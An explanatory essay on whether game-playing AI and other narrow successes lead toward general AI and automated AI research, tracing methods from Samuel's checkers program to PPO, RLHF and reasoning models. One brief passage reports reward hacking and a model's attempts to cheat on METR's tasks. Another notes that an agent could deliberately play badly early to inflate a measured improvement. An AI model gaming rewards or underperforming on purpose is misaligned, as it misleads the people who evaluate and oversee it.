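Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation, gave the opposing argument its name. If a program plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well, he pointed out, we can't conclude that it will play the rest well. To call early success a "first step" is to assume that the later steps are possible. The argument can be set out in three parts:

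1. Solving a sub-problem leads to general intelligence only if the methods that solved it can be developed to solve the rest.
2. Researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first, and the others may need different methods.
3. Early success is therefore not enough to show that the same methods will eventually produce general intelligence.

Bar-Hillel had a good example in machine translation. Researchers solved so many problems in the first year that a working system seemed close, but these were the simplest ones, and the "few" that remained were very hard. Dreyfus reports that in the ten years after the first mechanical dictionary, government agencies spent about $16 million on the field without getting the high-quality translation they had hoped for.

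Dreyfus extended the criticism to AI as a whole. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared such claims of progress to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon. The monkey does get closer with every branch, so its progress would look steady until it reached the top. In Dreyfus's own version, a man in the tree would do better to climb down and work on discovering fire and the wheel. Neither would bring him closer to the moon at first, but both belong to the history of technology that eventually got people there. By this argument, some work on limited problems can be valuable, but we can't identify it by how impressive its early results are.

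In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) restates the fallacy as the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on one continuum. Her examples of systems that people hailed as steps toward general AI are Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Like Dreyfus, she thinks the unexpected obstacle has always been common sense. She also explains why games are misleading. We notice the effort of playing chess but not the effort of recognising a face or following a conversation, so we assume that a machine that can play chess must be close to doing the other two, although chess turned out to be much easier for machines.

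### How language models bear on the fallacy

Dreyfus also predicted where digital computers would fail. He divided intelligent activity into four areas. He thought computers could handle the first two, simple associations and small formal problems such as tic-tac-toe, but would make only limited progress on the third, large formal problems such as chess and Go. He called the fourth, everyday activity without strict rules, and especially the use of natural language, "totally intractable" for them.

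Language models run on digital computers and use natural language fluently, so Dreyfus was wrong to think this impossible. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, had already pointed out that Dreyfus took his own inability to imagine an algorithm as a reason to believe that none existed. Anyone who says that AI will never choose good research questions may be making the same mistake.

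Dreyfus's diagnosis of the programs of his time has held up better. He thought researchers could not capture ordinary understanding by breaking it into explicit rules. Dreyfus and Dreyfus later distinguished this rule-based approach from a rival one that tried to model the brain and emphasised learning and statistics. Language models descend from the rival approach. Nobody built them by adding rules to the chess and translation programs of the 1960s, so their success doesn't show that those programs were early steps toward language models.

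GPT-3 was a step toward more general AI, although Mitchell used it in 2021 as an example of the fallacy. Its successors use the same basic method, with more data, more computing power and further training, and some now complete research tasks that would take a person several hours. Narrow successes can therefore lead to general ones. Bar-Hillel's narrower point still holds, because GPT-3 is the only one of Mitchell's three examples that led to more general AI, and its early scores alone could not have shown that it would.

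As researchers develop a method, the range of tasks it gets better at is stronger evidence of its prospects than its performance on any one of them. Making Deep Blue faster would have improved only its chess. GPT-3 could attempt translation, arithmetic and question answering without separate training for each, and larger models of its kind did better on many of these tasks. Even improvement across a range of tasks is not proof, because the range may not include the task that matters.

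Some critics now make Dreyfus's complaint about language models. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, lists six problems that researchers must solve before AGI: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Its claim that language models have made no progress on any of them is too strong, because an agent that completes nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks it receives must have some ability to plan and some reliability. But the list could still be right about what is missing. The agents that gave up their most ambitious research aims within ten hours could plan an experiment well enough but were bad at revising a plan over several days.

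### Parts that work only together

Even if solving a sub-problem supplies a necessary part, the whole system may not visibly improve. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011), in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, suggest that general intelligence depends on "cognitive synergy", meaning that its components work properly only together. They imagine a system that needs ten components. With eight it would be badly impaired, and with six or seven it might do almost nothing. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017), Goertzel describes one way components could depend on each other like this. Each kind of memory has its own way of creating knowledge, but eventually faces more possibilities than it can search and needs the others to narrow them down.

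Goertzel and Wigmore then hypothesise, more strongly, that for any particular task, researchers can build a simple specialised system that outperforms an incomplete general one. This could be true because a component that has to cooperate with many others is more complicated and harder to build than one that works alone. If the hypothesis is right, any test of partial progress will rank the specialised system above the one that is closer to general intelligence. For example, someone who wanted a good score on a video game in 2011 would have done better to write a program for that game than to build 60% of a general intelligence.

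They acknowledge that they have proved nothing. Language models are strong evidence against the second hypothesis, because they have overtaken specialised programs at many language tasks despite being incomplete by almost anyone's standard. The first hypothesis may still be true of research, where an agent can do most of the work well and still produce a worthless paper because it can't tell which results matter.

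Burnell and colleagues partly address the problem of measurement. Testing the ten faculties they propose separately could reveal an improvement in one even if the system as a whole got no better, but it would not show whether the faculties work well together.

Michael Littman, a computer scientist who mainly studies reinforcement learning, also expects important advances to be hard to notice. He describes human intelligence as many layers of interacting subsystems, most of them complex and hard to get right. He thinks getting one right will bring the whole system a step closer to human level but improve its performance very little. He expects the last five years before human-level AI to be "pretty boring", like a person's development between 12 and 17, with milestones that seem minor beside those of early childhood. In Goertzel and Wigmore's example, the last two components turn a badly impaired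 system into a complete one, which implies a much more dramatic final stage.

Both views make it reasonable to continue work that has not yet produced impressive results. They could also justify continuing almost any project, because a researcher at a dead end would see the same lack of improvement as one who had built nine of the ten components needed.

### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

How much a better part improves the whole depends on which part it is. In an invented example, a research project has five stages, all of which must succeed. An agent has a 0.9 chance of success at each of four stages, such as designing and running experiments, and a 0.2 chance at the fifth, such as judging what the results show. If the chances are independent, the project succeeds with probability 0.9⁴ × 0.2, or about 13%. Raising the chance at the fifth stage to 0.9 would increase this to about 59%, while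 making the other four certain to succeed would increase it only to 20%.

| Change | Chance that the whole project succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 13% |
| One strong stage rises from 0.9 to 0.99 | 14% |
| All four strong stages become perfect | 20% |
| The weak stage rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 26% |
| The weak stage rises from 0.2 to 0.9 | 59% |

Cutting a strong stage's failures by 90% would look like a large improvement on a test of that stage, but it would raise the agent's overall success rate by only about one percentage point. Improving a weak stage would help the agent more, even if that stage still failed more than half the time.

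Progress is much harder to see when two stages are weak. If two of the five have a 0.2 chance of success and the others 0.9, the project succeeds about 3% of the time. Raising one weak stage to 0.9 brings this to 13%, and then raising the other brings it to 59%. This supports Littman's view that a real advance may have little visible effect, but it suggests that the final stretch would not be boring, because the last improvement would have a large effect.

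In real projects, the odds are often better because an agent can try again. Five independent attempts at a stage with a 0.2 chance of success give a 67% chance of at least one success, which would raise the original 13% to 44%. But the agent has to recognise which attempt succeeded, which is easy when a program can check the answer. If the weak stage is judging results, repeated attempts may just produce more bad results that the agent thinks are good.

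Speed is subject to a similar limit, known as Amdahl's law after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI takes over 80% of the work, measured by the time it used to take. The other 20% still takes as long as before, so the whole can be at most five times faster, even if AI does its part instantly. If AI does its part 10 times faster than people, the whole becomes about 3.6 times faster, and if AI is 100 times faster, about 4.8 times. If AI is only 10 times faster but takes over 90% of the work, the whole becomes about 5.3 times faster. Taking over half of the remaining human work therefore speeds up the whole more than making AI ten times faster at the work it already does.

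The cap rises steeply as the human share of the work shrinks. It is 10 when AI does 90% of the work and 100 when AI does 99%. It disappears when people have nothing left to do, though a shortage of computing power could still hold research back. A sub-problem that helped AI take over the last 1% of the work could therefore matter more to an intelligence explosion than one that helped with the first 50%.

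Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, which may be too pessimistic. If experiments become quick and inexpensive, a company can run ten instead of spending a week deciding which one to run, replacing some slow human judgement with fast machine work. A fivefold speed-up would also be enormous even if it went no further.

These calculations are a reason to choose the weakest stage of research as a sub-problem, but progress on it helps only if the agent gets better at that stage in actual research. An agent might learn to drop bad plans 40% of the time in a game, up from 20%. If it still drops them only 20% of the time when it does research, the chance of completing the project remains 13%.

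## What did game research pass on to general AI systems?

Even if skills learned in a game don't carry over to research, later systems may still reuse methods from game research. Such reuse is easy to claim in hindsight, since almost any learning procedure looks a little like playing a game. The claim is well supported when the later system uses the same algorithm and its developers cite where they got it. Similarity between two methods is much weaker evidence. Even when the link is documented, games may get too much credit if researchers only used them to test an idea from another field.

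### Learning from the next prediction

A program that learns only whether it won has to work out which of its many moves deserve the credit. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier one. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, turned this into a general theory, temporal-difference learning, and credited Samuel with the earliest use. The simplest version of the rule is

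V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here V(s) is the estimated value of position s, s′ is the next position, r is any reward received on the way, and γ discounts later rewards as before. The learning rate α sets how much new evidence changes the estimate. The expression in brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one.

Sutton's example shows why this can beat waiting for the result. Suppose a program reaches a position it has never seen, which leads to a position it knows to be bad because players win from there only 10% of the time. This time it gets lucky and wins. Let V be the chance of winning, with a starting estimate of 0.5 for the new position, α = 0.1, γ = 1 and no reward until the end. The temporal-difference update is

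0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.1 − 0.5) = 0.46

The program's estimate for the new position is now slightly lower, which is right. If it had learned from the final result alone, one lucky game would have raised the estimate to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55.

Temporal-difference learning appeared first in Samuel's checkers program, but psychology seems to have contributed at least as much to the general method. Andrew Barto, who worked on it with Sutton, says in *Developing the Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM) that the idea came from theories of animal learning, in which something that predicts a reward comes to act as a reward itself. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine signals in the brain look much like temporal-difference errors.

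Gerald Tesauro combined temporal-difference learning with a neural network in TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing against itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that the network played randomly at first, in games that could last thousands of moves. After 200,000 games, a network given only the locations of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon, his earlier program, which had learned from human experts' games. When Tesauro added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, TD-Gammon surpassed every previous program. A later version lost a 40-game session to former world champion Bill Robertie by one point, and experts changed some of their standard opening moves after studying its analysis.

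But backgammon turned out to be unusually easy to learn in this way. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, Pollack and Blair (1998) trained a network without temporal-difference learning. They made small random changes to its weights, had the changed version play the original, and moved the original slightly towards the changed version whenever it won. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against a moderately good program. It was far weaker than TD-Gammon, but it showed that a very crude method could learn a lot from backgammon. Pollack and Blair concluded that temporal-difference learning had helped TD-Gammon but was "not essential for its success".

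Tesauro suggested that some features of backgammon help a program learn it. The dice force the program to see a wide variety of positions, and they help ensure that even random games eventually end. Small changes in a position also tend to make small changes in the chance of winning, which makes that chance easier for a network to learn. He hoped for uses in robot control and financial trading, but he pointed out that a trading program has limited historical data, whereas a backgammon program can play as many games as needed.

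### Atari and deep Q-learning

Early attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in chess, checkers and Go went less well, and many researchers decided that the approach was a special case. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, returned to it with much larger networks and faster computers. They used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action instead of each position. After taking action a in situation s, the program moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

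r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available next. If an action earns 1 point, the best next action has an estimated value of 10 and γ is 0.99, the target is 10.9. As in temporal-difference learning, the program corrects one guess with a later guess.

Large networks had often become unstable when trained by reinforcement learning. Successive frames of a video game are nearly identical, and the program's own actions determine which frames come next. For example, if it mostly moves left, most of its new experience will come from the left of the screen, which can reinforce that tendency. Mnih and colleagues stored the program's last million frames of experience and trained on random samples from them, a technique called experience replay. Their program received only the screen images and the score as input. With the same network design and settings for seven Atari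 games, it beat all earlier learning methods on six and an expert human player on three.

Most of the methods that Mnih and colleagues combined came from outside games. Christopher Watkins, who invented Q-learning, recalls in *Turing Award 2025* that he got the idea by asking how an animal could learn the best behaviour in an environment it did not understand. He found the mathematics in a 1962 book on dynamic programming, a way of planning a sequence of decisions. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) credits experience replay to work by Lin in 1992. Deep networks had already succeeded in computer vision and speech recognition. Games contributed TD-Gammon, which Mnih and colleagues named as their starting point, and varied problems on which to get the combination working.

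Deep Q-learning has had little direct influence on general AI systems, because developers of language models mostly use other reinforcement learning algorithms. Its indirect influence was larger because it persuaded game researchers that deep networks could be fast and accurate enough to use. According to *Learning to Play*, researchers had widely believed that these networks were too slow or too inaccurate, and many students' failed attempts had seemed to confirm it.

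### How search and a network train each other

Chess programs traditionally looked at every move, in case a harmless-looking one hid a strong attack. Go has too many moves for this, so in 2006 game researchers invented Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising lines of play and ignores others. It made Go programs much stronger, though not strong enough to beat professionals.

AlphaGo added two neural networks to its search. One proposed moves and the other predicted the winner, so the search could concentrate on sensible moves without playing every line to the end. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the program first learned from thousands of expert games and then played against versions of itself. In March 2016, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

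AlphaZero dropped the human games and used search and learning to improve each other. Suppose there are three legal moves, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The search then simulates 800 lines of play, favouring moves that the network rates highly, that have led to good positions so far, or that it has seldom tried. If it tries the three moves 200, 560 and 40 times, those counts give new probabilities of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The search has found that the second move is better than the network estimated. AlphaZero uses the new probabilities to choose its move and later trains the network to match them. The improved network makes the next search better, and that search provides better probabilities for further training.

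The training rule minimises

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's predicted result v with the actual result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the term is 0.64. The second term compares the network's move probabilities p with the search's probabilities π. It is about 1.10 in the example and would fall to its minimum of about 0.75 if p matched π. The last term penalises very large weights θ. Without the first term, the network and the search could reinforce each other's mistakes. The first term helps prevent this because the rules of the game determine z, regardless of what either of them predicts.

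AlphaZero still needed the rules of the game to look ahead. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, removed this requirement in MuZero, which has three learned parts:

- A representation function turns what the program has observed into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state.
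- A prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates its value and the best actions.

MuZero searches through these imagined states instead of real positions. A hidden state has to lead to good predictions of rewards, values and actions, but it does not have to describe the board or screen accurately. In Atari games, MuZero also learns from its own later value estimates, as in temporal-difference learning. It matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and it outscored the previous best Atari program in 42 of 57 games.

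In principle, an agent that learns a model of its environment, as MuZero does, can plan even where nobody can write down the rules, as in AI research. A research agent could learn to predict how experiments would turn out and run only the promising ones. But even the version of MuZero designed to learn from less experience used 200 million frames per Atari game, or about 39 days of continuous play, and no research agent can run that many full-size experiments. Planning also helped MuZero much less in Atari than in Go, possibly because its learned model was less accurate in Atari.

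### From Atari and Dota to language models

The best-documented path from game research to general AI systems is through policy-gradient methods, which change an agent's policy directly. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than expected and less likely if it turns out worse. But a few lucky or unlucky results can cause a large change that ruins the policy.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced a simple way to limit such changes, known as PPO. Let ρ be an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its advantage, meaning how much better than expected it turned out. As *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out, PPO maximises the average of

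min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, if an action with a probability of 0.10 went well, the agent gains by raising the probability to 0.12 but gets no further benefit from going beyond that. To estimate A, PPO adds up temporal-difference errors, with less weight on later ones, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains. The bracketed expression in Samuel's and Sutton's rule is therefore still part of PPO.

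Schulman and colleagues developed PPO as a general method and tested it on simulated robots as well as Atari games. Its largest early test was OpenAI Five, which played the team strategy game Dota 2. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that they tried several other methods before PPO, which was the first to show progress. A Dota 2 game involves about 20,000 decisions, compared with roughly 150 moves in Go, and each team sees only part of the map. OpenAI Five trained for ten months, mostly by playing against its current version, with 20% of games against older versions. It beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019, though it supported only 17 of the game's 117 characters and followed hand-written rules for buying items.

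OpenAI Five introduced little that was new in its algorithms. Berner and colleagues say the key was running existing methods on an unprecedented scale, and they had to build much of the software to do so. They also developed a technique they called surgery, which let them change the network's design or inputs about every two weeks without losing what it had learned. OpenAI Five showed that PPO kept working with far more computing power and over long sequences of decisions, which researchers could not have known from work on Atari games.

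Other researchers were using games to study how people could teach an agent a task that has no score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and asked which was better. A second network learned to predict these judgements, and its predictions served as the agent's reward. The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour. Games were useful for this research because researchers could hide the score from the agent, train it on human judgements and then use the score to check how well it had done.

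*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined these comparisons with demonstrations. In seven of nine games, the resulting agent did better than one that only imitated people. The researchers also found reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward without doing what people wanted. GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts to cheat on METR's tasks are a recent version of the same problem.

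Ouyang and colleagues cited Christiano and colleagues' method and applied it to GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They trained the model on good answers written by people, trained a second model to predict which answers people preferred, and used PPO to make the preferred kinds of answer more likely. People preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The citation documents the link to the earlier method, which used the same basic procedure and the same kind of human judgements. This work changed how companies train general AI systems.

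It is less clear that language models needed PPO in particular. *InstructionCP* (2024) describes later methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, that train the model directly on people's comparisons without first learning a reward function. Since these methods can do a similar job, PPO may have brought the change forward by only a few years. Game research's more lasting contribution was probably evidence that a network could learn a useful goal from comparisons between examples, though some of that evidence came from simulated robots.

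Reasoning models, language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer, also draw on PPO. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a PPO variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it later used to train its R1 reasoning model. The model writes several answers to the same question, and a program checks them. To calculate each answer's advantage, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from the answer's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the better answers more likely, while limiting large changes as PPO does.

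GRPO has no network that estimates values, so this branch no longer uses temporal-difference errors, the oldest idea from games. It keeps the clipping, which Schulman and colleagues didn't develop for games in particular. A program that marks answers right or wrong resembles the rules of Go, but programmers were running automatic tests long before AlphaGo. Other leading companies publish much less about how they train reasoning models, so outsiders can't trace the origins of all their methods.

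A reasoning model may try one approach, notice a mistake and go back, which looks like a search through possible moves. It can do this within a single piece of text, whereas AlphaZero uses a separate procedure that builds a tree of positions and counts its visits to each. MuZero is a closer parallel. After training, its network played Atari well with almost no search, which suggested to Schrittwieser and colleagues that it had absorbed the benefits of searching. Something similar may happen when a language model learns to reason, but the resemblance would not be evidence that its developers used MuZero's method.

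Games helped researchers learn how to do reinforcement learning on a large scale, even though the final algorithm contains few ideas specific to games. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks is the branch that matters most for AI research ability, because these checks work well for coding, which is a large part of AI research.

### Search outside games

DeepMind has also applied AlphaZero's combination of search and learning outside games. AlphaTensor (2022), which is based directly on AlphaZero, looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks process. DeepMind turned this problem into a one-player game in which each move uses one multiplication, so finishing in fewer moves means finding a faster method. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications, where the previous best method took 49. However, the new method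 works only in a special arithmetic with just the numbers 0 and 1, which does not suit the ordinary training of neural networks.

AlphaProof also applies methods from game research, in this case to mathematical proof. A position is whatever remains to be proved, and a move is a step in the proof. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. It combines AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning with a language model, so it draws on work on text as well as game research.

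Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, traces several other systems back to AlphaGo, but some of these links are weaker, including the one to AlphaEvolve (2025). In AlphaEvolve, language models propose changes to a computer program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Hassabis's comparison of this process to AlphaGo's search for the best move is a fair analogy, but it doesn't show that AlphaEvolve was developed from AlphaGo. Repeatedly altering and selecting programs is an evolutionary method that researchers had used for decades, and AlphaEvolve does not use AlphaZero's training loop.

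AlphaEvolve has a much weaker link to games than AlphaTensor, but it has had a clearer effect on AI development. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation used to train Gemini, the company's language model, cutting total training time by about 1%. This is a small example of AI improving AI. AlphaTensor set a more striking mathematical record, but its practical value is less obvious.

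Other claims are hard to assess. Hassabis says that Gemini's Deep Think mode reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with an approach "inspired by AlphaGo", and that recent Gemini models use some techniques from AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He doesn't specify which techniques, and he has an interest in presenting the company's history as steady progress. He also includes AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but it learned mainly from known protein structures and used neither self-play nor tree search. AlphaGo's main contribution there may have been confidence, since Hassabis remembers concluding after the match in Seoul that the technology was ready for science.

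### The parts that came from elsewhere

Language models get most of their generality from learning to predict text, a stage of training that has little to do with games. GPT-3 acquired its wide range of abilities this way, before anyone trained it with reinforcement learning. Claude Shannon, who also proposed an early design for a chess program, was measuring how well people could guess the next letter of a text by about 1950. Speech recognition researchers later built statistical models to predict words.

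Nearly all large language models now use some version of the transformer, a network design that came from machine translation. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017 and tested it on translation from English into German and French. It lets a model weigh every word in a passage against every other word, and it suited modern chips because it could process a whole passage at once during training.

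| Part of a current reasoning model | Where researchers developed it | What game research contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight | General neural network research | Nothing essential; game programs adopted it |
| The transformer | Machine translation | Nothing |
| Learning to predict text | Information theory and speech recognition | Very little |
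| Learning from human preferences | Simulated robots and Atari | A test with a known score to check against |
| PPO and its variants | General reinforcement learning, then language models | Test problems and proof that PPO worked on a large scale |
| Rewards from automatic checks | Mathematics and programming | A well-known example of learning from a clear result |

Backpropagation, which underlies AlphaGo and AlphaZero as well as language models, moved from general research into games. Barto says that he and Sutton had tried training networks with reinforcement learning alone, but backpropagation was much faster, so reinforcement learning researchers became "consumers" of it.

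Game projects could also have influenced language models by convincing companies that simple methods were worth scaling up. OpenAI is the most plausible example, since Greg Brockman, Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever all worked on OpenAI Five and had leading roles at the company. OpenAI Five gave staff experience of very large training runs and may have strengthened the company's belief in scale. But it can't have been the reason OpenAI began training language models on large amounts of text, because the company had already released GPT-1 when OpenAI Five's final training run began in June 2018. It also announced GPT-2 two months before OpenAI Five beat the world champions.

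Without game research, there would probably still have been large language models that could write fluently and attempt many tasks. Reinforcement learning might have been applied to them in a different form, or later, though how much later is a guess. This would have mattered for AI research, because a model trained to run experiments correctly is much more useful for that work than one that only continues text plausibly.

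### Did games show that scale wins?

The most influential lesson from game research is about research strategy rather than any one algorithm. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and is satisfying, but progress then stalls, and a simpler method that can use more computing power eventually overtakes theirs. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so methods that benefit from more of it win in the long run. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two kinds of method that can use almost any amount.

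Sutton gives four main examples. In chess, Deep Blue's massive search beat programs that tried to reason about the game as people do. In Go, enormous efforts to use human knowledge achieved little compared with search and self-play. In speech recognition, starting with a competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learned their own features replaced hand-designed features.

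Two of the four examples, speech and vision, are not games, and the speech example began long before Deep Blue or AlphaGo. The lesson would therefore have some support even if nobody had written a game program. Speech and vision are also better evidence that it applies to the real world. A game program can use computing power to generate more experience by playing more games, but a speech program needs recordings of people talking.

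The chess example is weaker evidence for search than it looks. Deep Blue's 1997 win relied on hand-tuned scoring rules as well as massive search. Twenty years later, Stockfish, a leading chess program, still used features crafted by human experts. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself, beat Stockfish while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero's training used 5,000 specialised chips to generate games, so the result still fits Sutton's claim about computing power.

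Games are better for testing the lesson under controlled conditions, because researchers can change one thing and measure the effect on play. The results are mixed. Without knowledge of strategy, TD-Gammon's network only equalled the program that had learned from experts, and it became the world's best backgammon program after Tesauro gave it human-designed features. This agrees with Sutton's view that such knowledge helps in the short run. AlphaGo first learned from human games, and its successor AlphaGo Zero became stronger without them. MuZero then equalled AlphaZero without being given the rules. But these programs kept some built-in structure. Their networks are designed to detect the same local patterns anywhere on the board, which suits Go well because its rules are the same everywhere.

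Even many such results would not show where the lesson stops applying. The economist Brad DeLong asks in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025) how wide a range of problems resembles search and learning, and what researchers should do about the rest. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *the bitter lesson an article about compute vs human* objects that a program can search only within a defined set of possibilities, and that existing methods use comparatively simple sets, such as board positions or a network's weights. Someone has to choose that set, and while the choice is obvious in Go, it may be the hardest part of AI research.

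Sutton also chose his examples in hindsight. A fair test would include the times researchers scaled up a simple method without success, such as the early attempts to copy TD-Gammon in chess and Go. Sutton could reply that those researchers lacked enough computing power, which seems partly true for Go. But if every failure can be explained this way, no failure could count against the lesson. Games illustrate the lesson well, but speech, vision and later language models provide stronger evidence for it.

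Sutton's argument also relies on computing becoming ever cheaper, so it offers only limited support for the idea of an intelligence explosion driven by software, which would have to continue on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Game results in which a better algorithm needed less computation or experience are more relevant. MuZero slightly surpassed AlphaZero at Go with less computation for each position it considered, and it beat the previous best program's average Atari scores with about half as much experience.

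## Does learning many games help with unfamiliar games?

MuZero's learning procedure worked for Go, chess and dozens of Atari games, but each network it produced could play only one of them. Skill at a game is how well an agent plays it after practice, whereas the ability to learn games is how quickly the agent gets good at one that neither it nor its designers have seen. Suppose one program plays chess superbly after millions of practice games and another plays fairly well after an afternoon of practice. The second is the better learner, even though it would lose to the first. AI research consists largely of problems that nobody has solved, so the ability to learn would be much more useful there than skill at any one game.

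An agent may do well at unfamiliar games for reasons other than practice on other games. A language model, for example, may have learned what it needs from text and code. Its success would then show that a general model can learn games, but not that practising games made it general. To show that games helped, researchers have to compare agents that practised on many games with similar agents that did not.

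### Playing a new game from its rules

In general game playing, a program learns the rules only when the contest begins. *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (2026) describes the aim as agents that can play a wide variety of games without being programmed for each one. In the Stanford General Game Playing Competition, each program receives the rules in a formal language, has a short time to prepare and then plays. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber, 2011) explains that this language specifies objects, legal moves and their effects in such detail that tic-tac-toe takes two pages. The language covers only games with a finite number of positions and no hidden information, so it can describe chess but not poker.

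A program that has the exact rules can simulate play and search for good moves without learning anything from earlier games. Schaul and colleagues point out that the competition therefore favours reasoning over learning. A winning program has a method that works for many games, but its success is not evidence that practice on many games helps with unfamiliar ones.

General video game playing extends the idea to arcade-style games. The Video Game Description Language defines 2D games by their mechanics and level layouts, and the General Video Game AI framework runs them and evaluates the players. *Spatial Reasoning in LLM Game Agents* (2026) uses both to test language models, which receive a description of the mechanics and a grid of object names. The test mainly measures planning, because the models don't have to interpret images or discover the rules.

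Planning methods carry over to new games more easily than trained skills do, but they need a fast and accurate simulator. Most modern video games can't provide one, according to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, which summarises a 2026 paper by the computer scientist Julian Togelius and colleagues. AI research can't provide one either.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning do not need to be given a game's rules, but what they learn is often tied to the exact game they practised on. NYU Tandon reports that changing the colours on the screen or moving objects slightly can make a trained agent ineffective. This happens because training rewards any strategy that works. If the exit is always on the right, an agent can win by always going right, without learning what an exit looks like. If the exit moves from level to level, that shortcut stops working and recognising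 the exit becomes useful. This is the main reason to expect practice on many varied games to help with new ones.

### Three ways to measure general ability

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of intelligence in 2007. They define it informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and formally as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The terms have the following meanings:

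- π is the agent, described by how it chooses its actions.
- μ is an environment, which includes both how the world responds to each action and what it rewards. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that fully describes it.
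- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about 1 in 1,000, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about 1 in 1,000,000.

A superhuman Go program that failed at everything else would get a very low score, since Go is only one term in the sum. Simple environments each count for more than complex ones, but Schaul and colleagues argue that there are many more complex environments, so together they still carry substantial weight. They also think it reasonable to doubt the general intelligence of a mathematical genius who can't tie a shoelace.

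Nobody can calculate Υ, because no procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Υ also doesn't account for computation time, so an agent that needed a billion years to choose each move would score as well as one that made the same moves instantly.

Schaul and colleagues make the measure practical by restricting it to games. They replace K(μ) with l(μ) + log τ(μ), where l is the length of the game's description in a chosen language and τ is the time a computer needs to run the game. If the logarithm is to base 2, doubling the running time counts the same as adding one bit to the description. A tester then draws games at random, with simpler games more likely to come up, and averages the agent's results:

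Υ̂(π) = (1/n) Σ V(π, μ)

Here n is the number of games drawn. The weights disappear from the formula because the sampling already favours simple games. The estimate gets more accurate as the tester draws more games.

Each game has a time limit and two phases. Rewards don't count during the first phase, so the agent can explore without being penalised for bad moves. The agent decides when to start the second phase, in which rewards count. Schaul and colleagues considered scoring the improvement between early and late attempts instead, but an agent could exploit that by deliberately playing badly at first.

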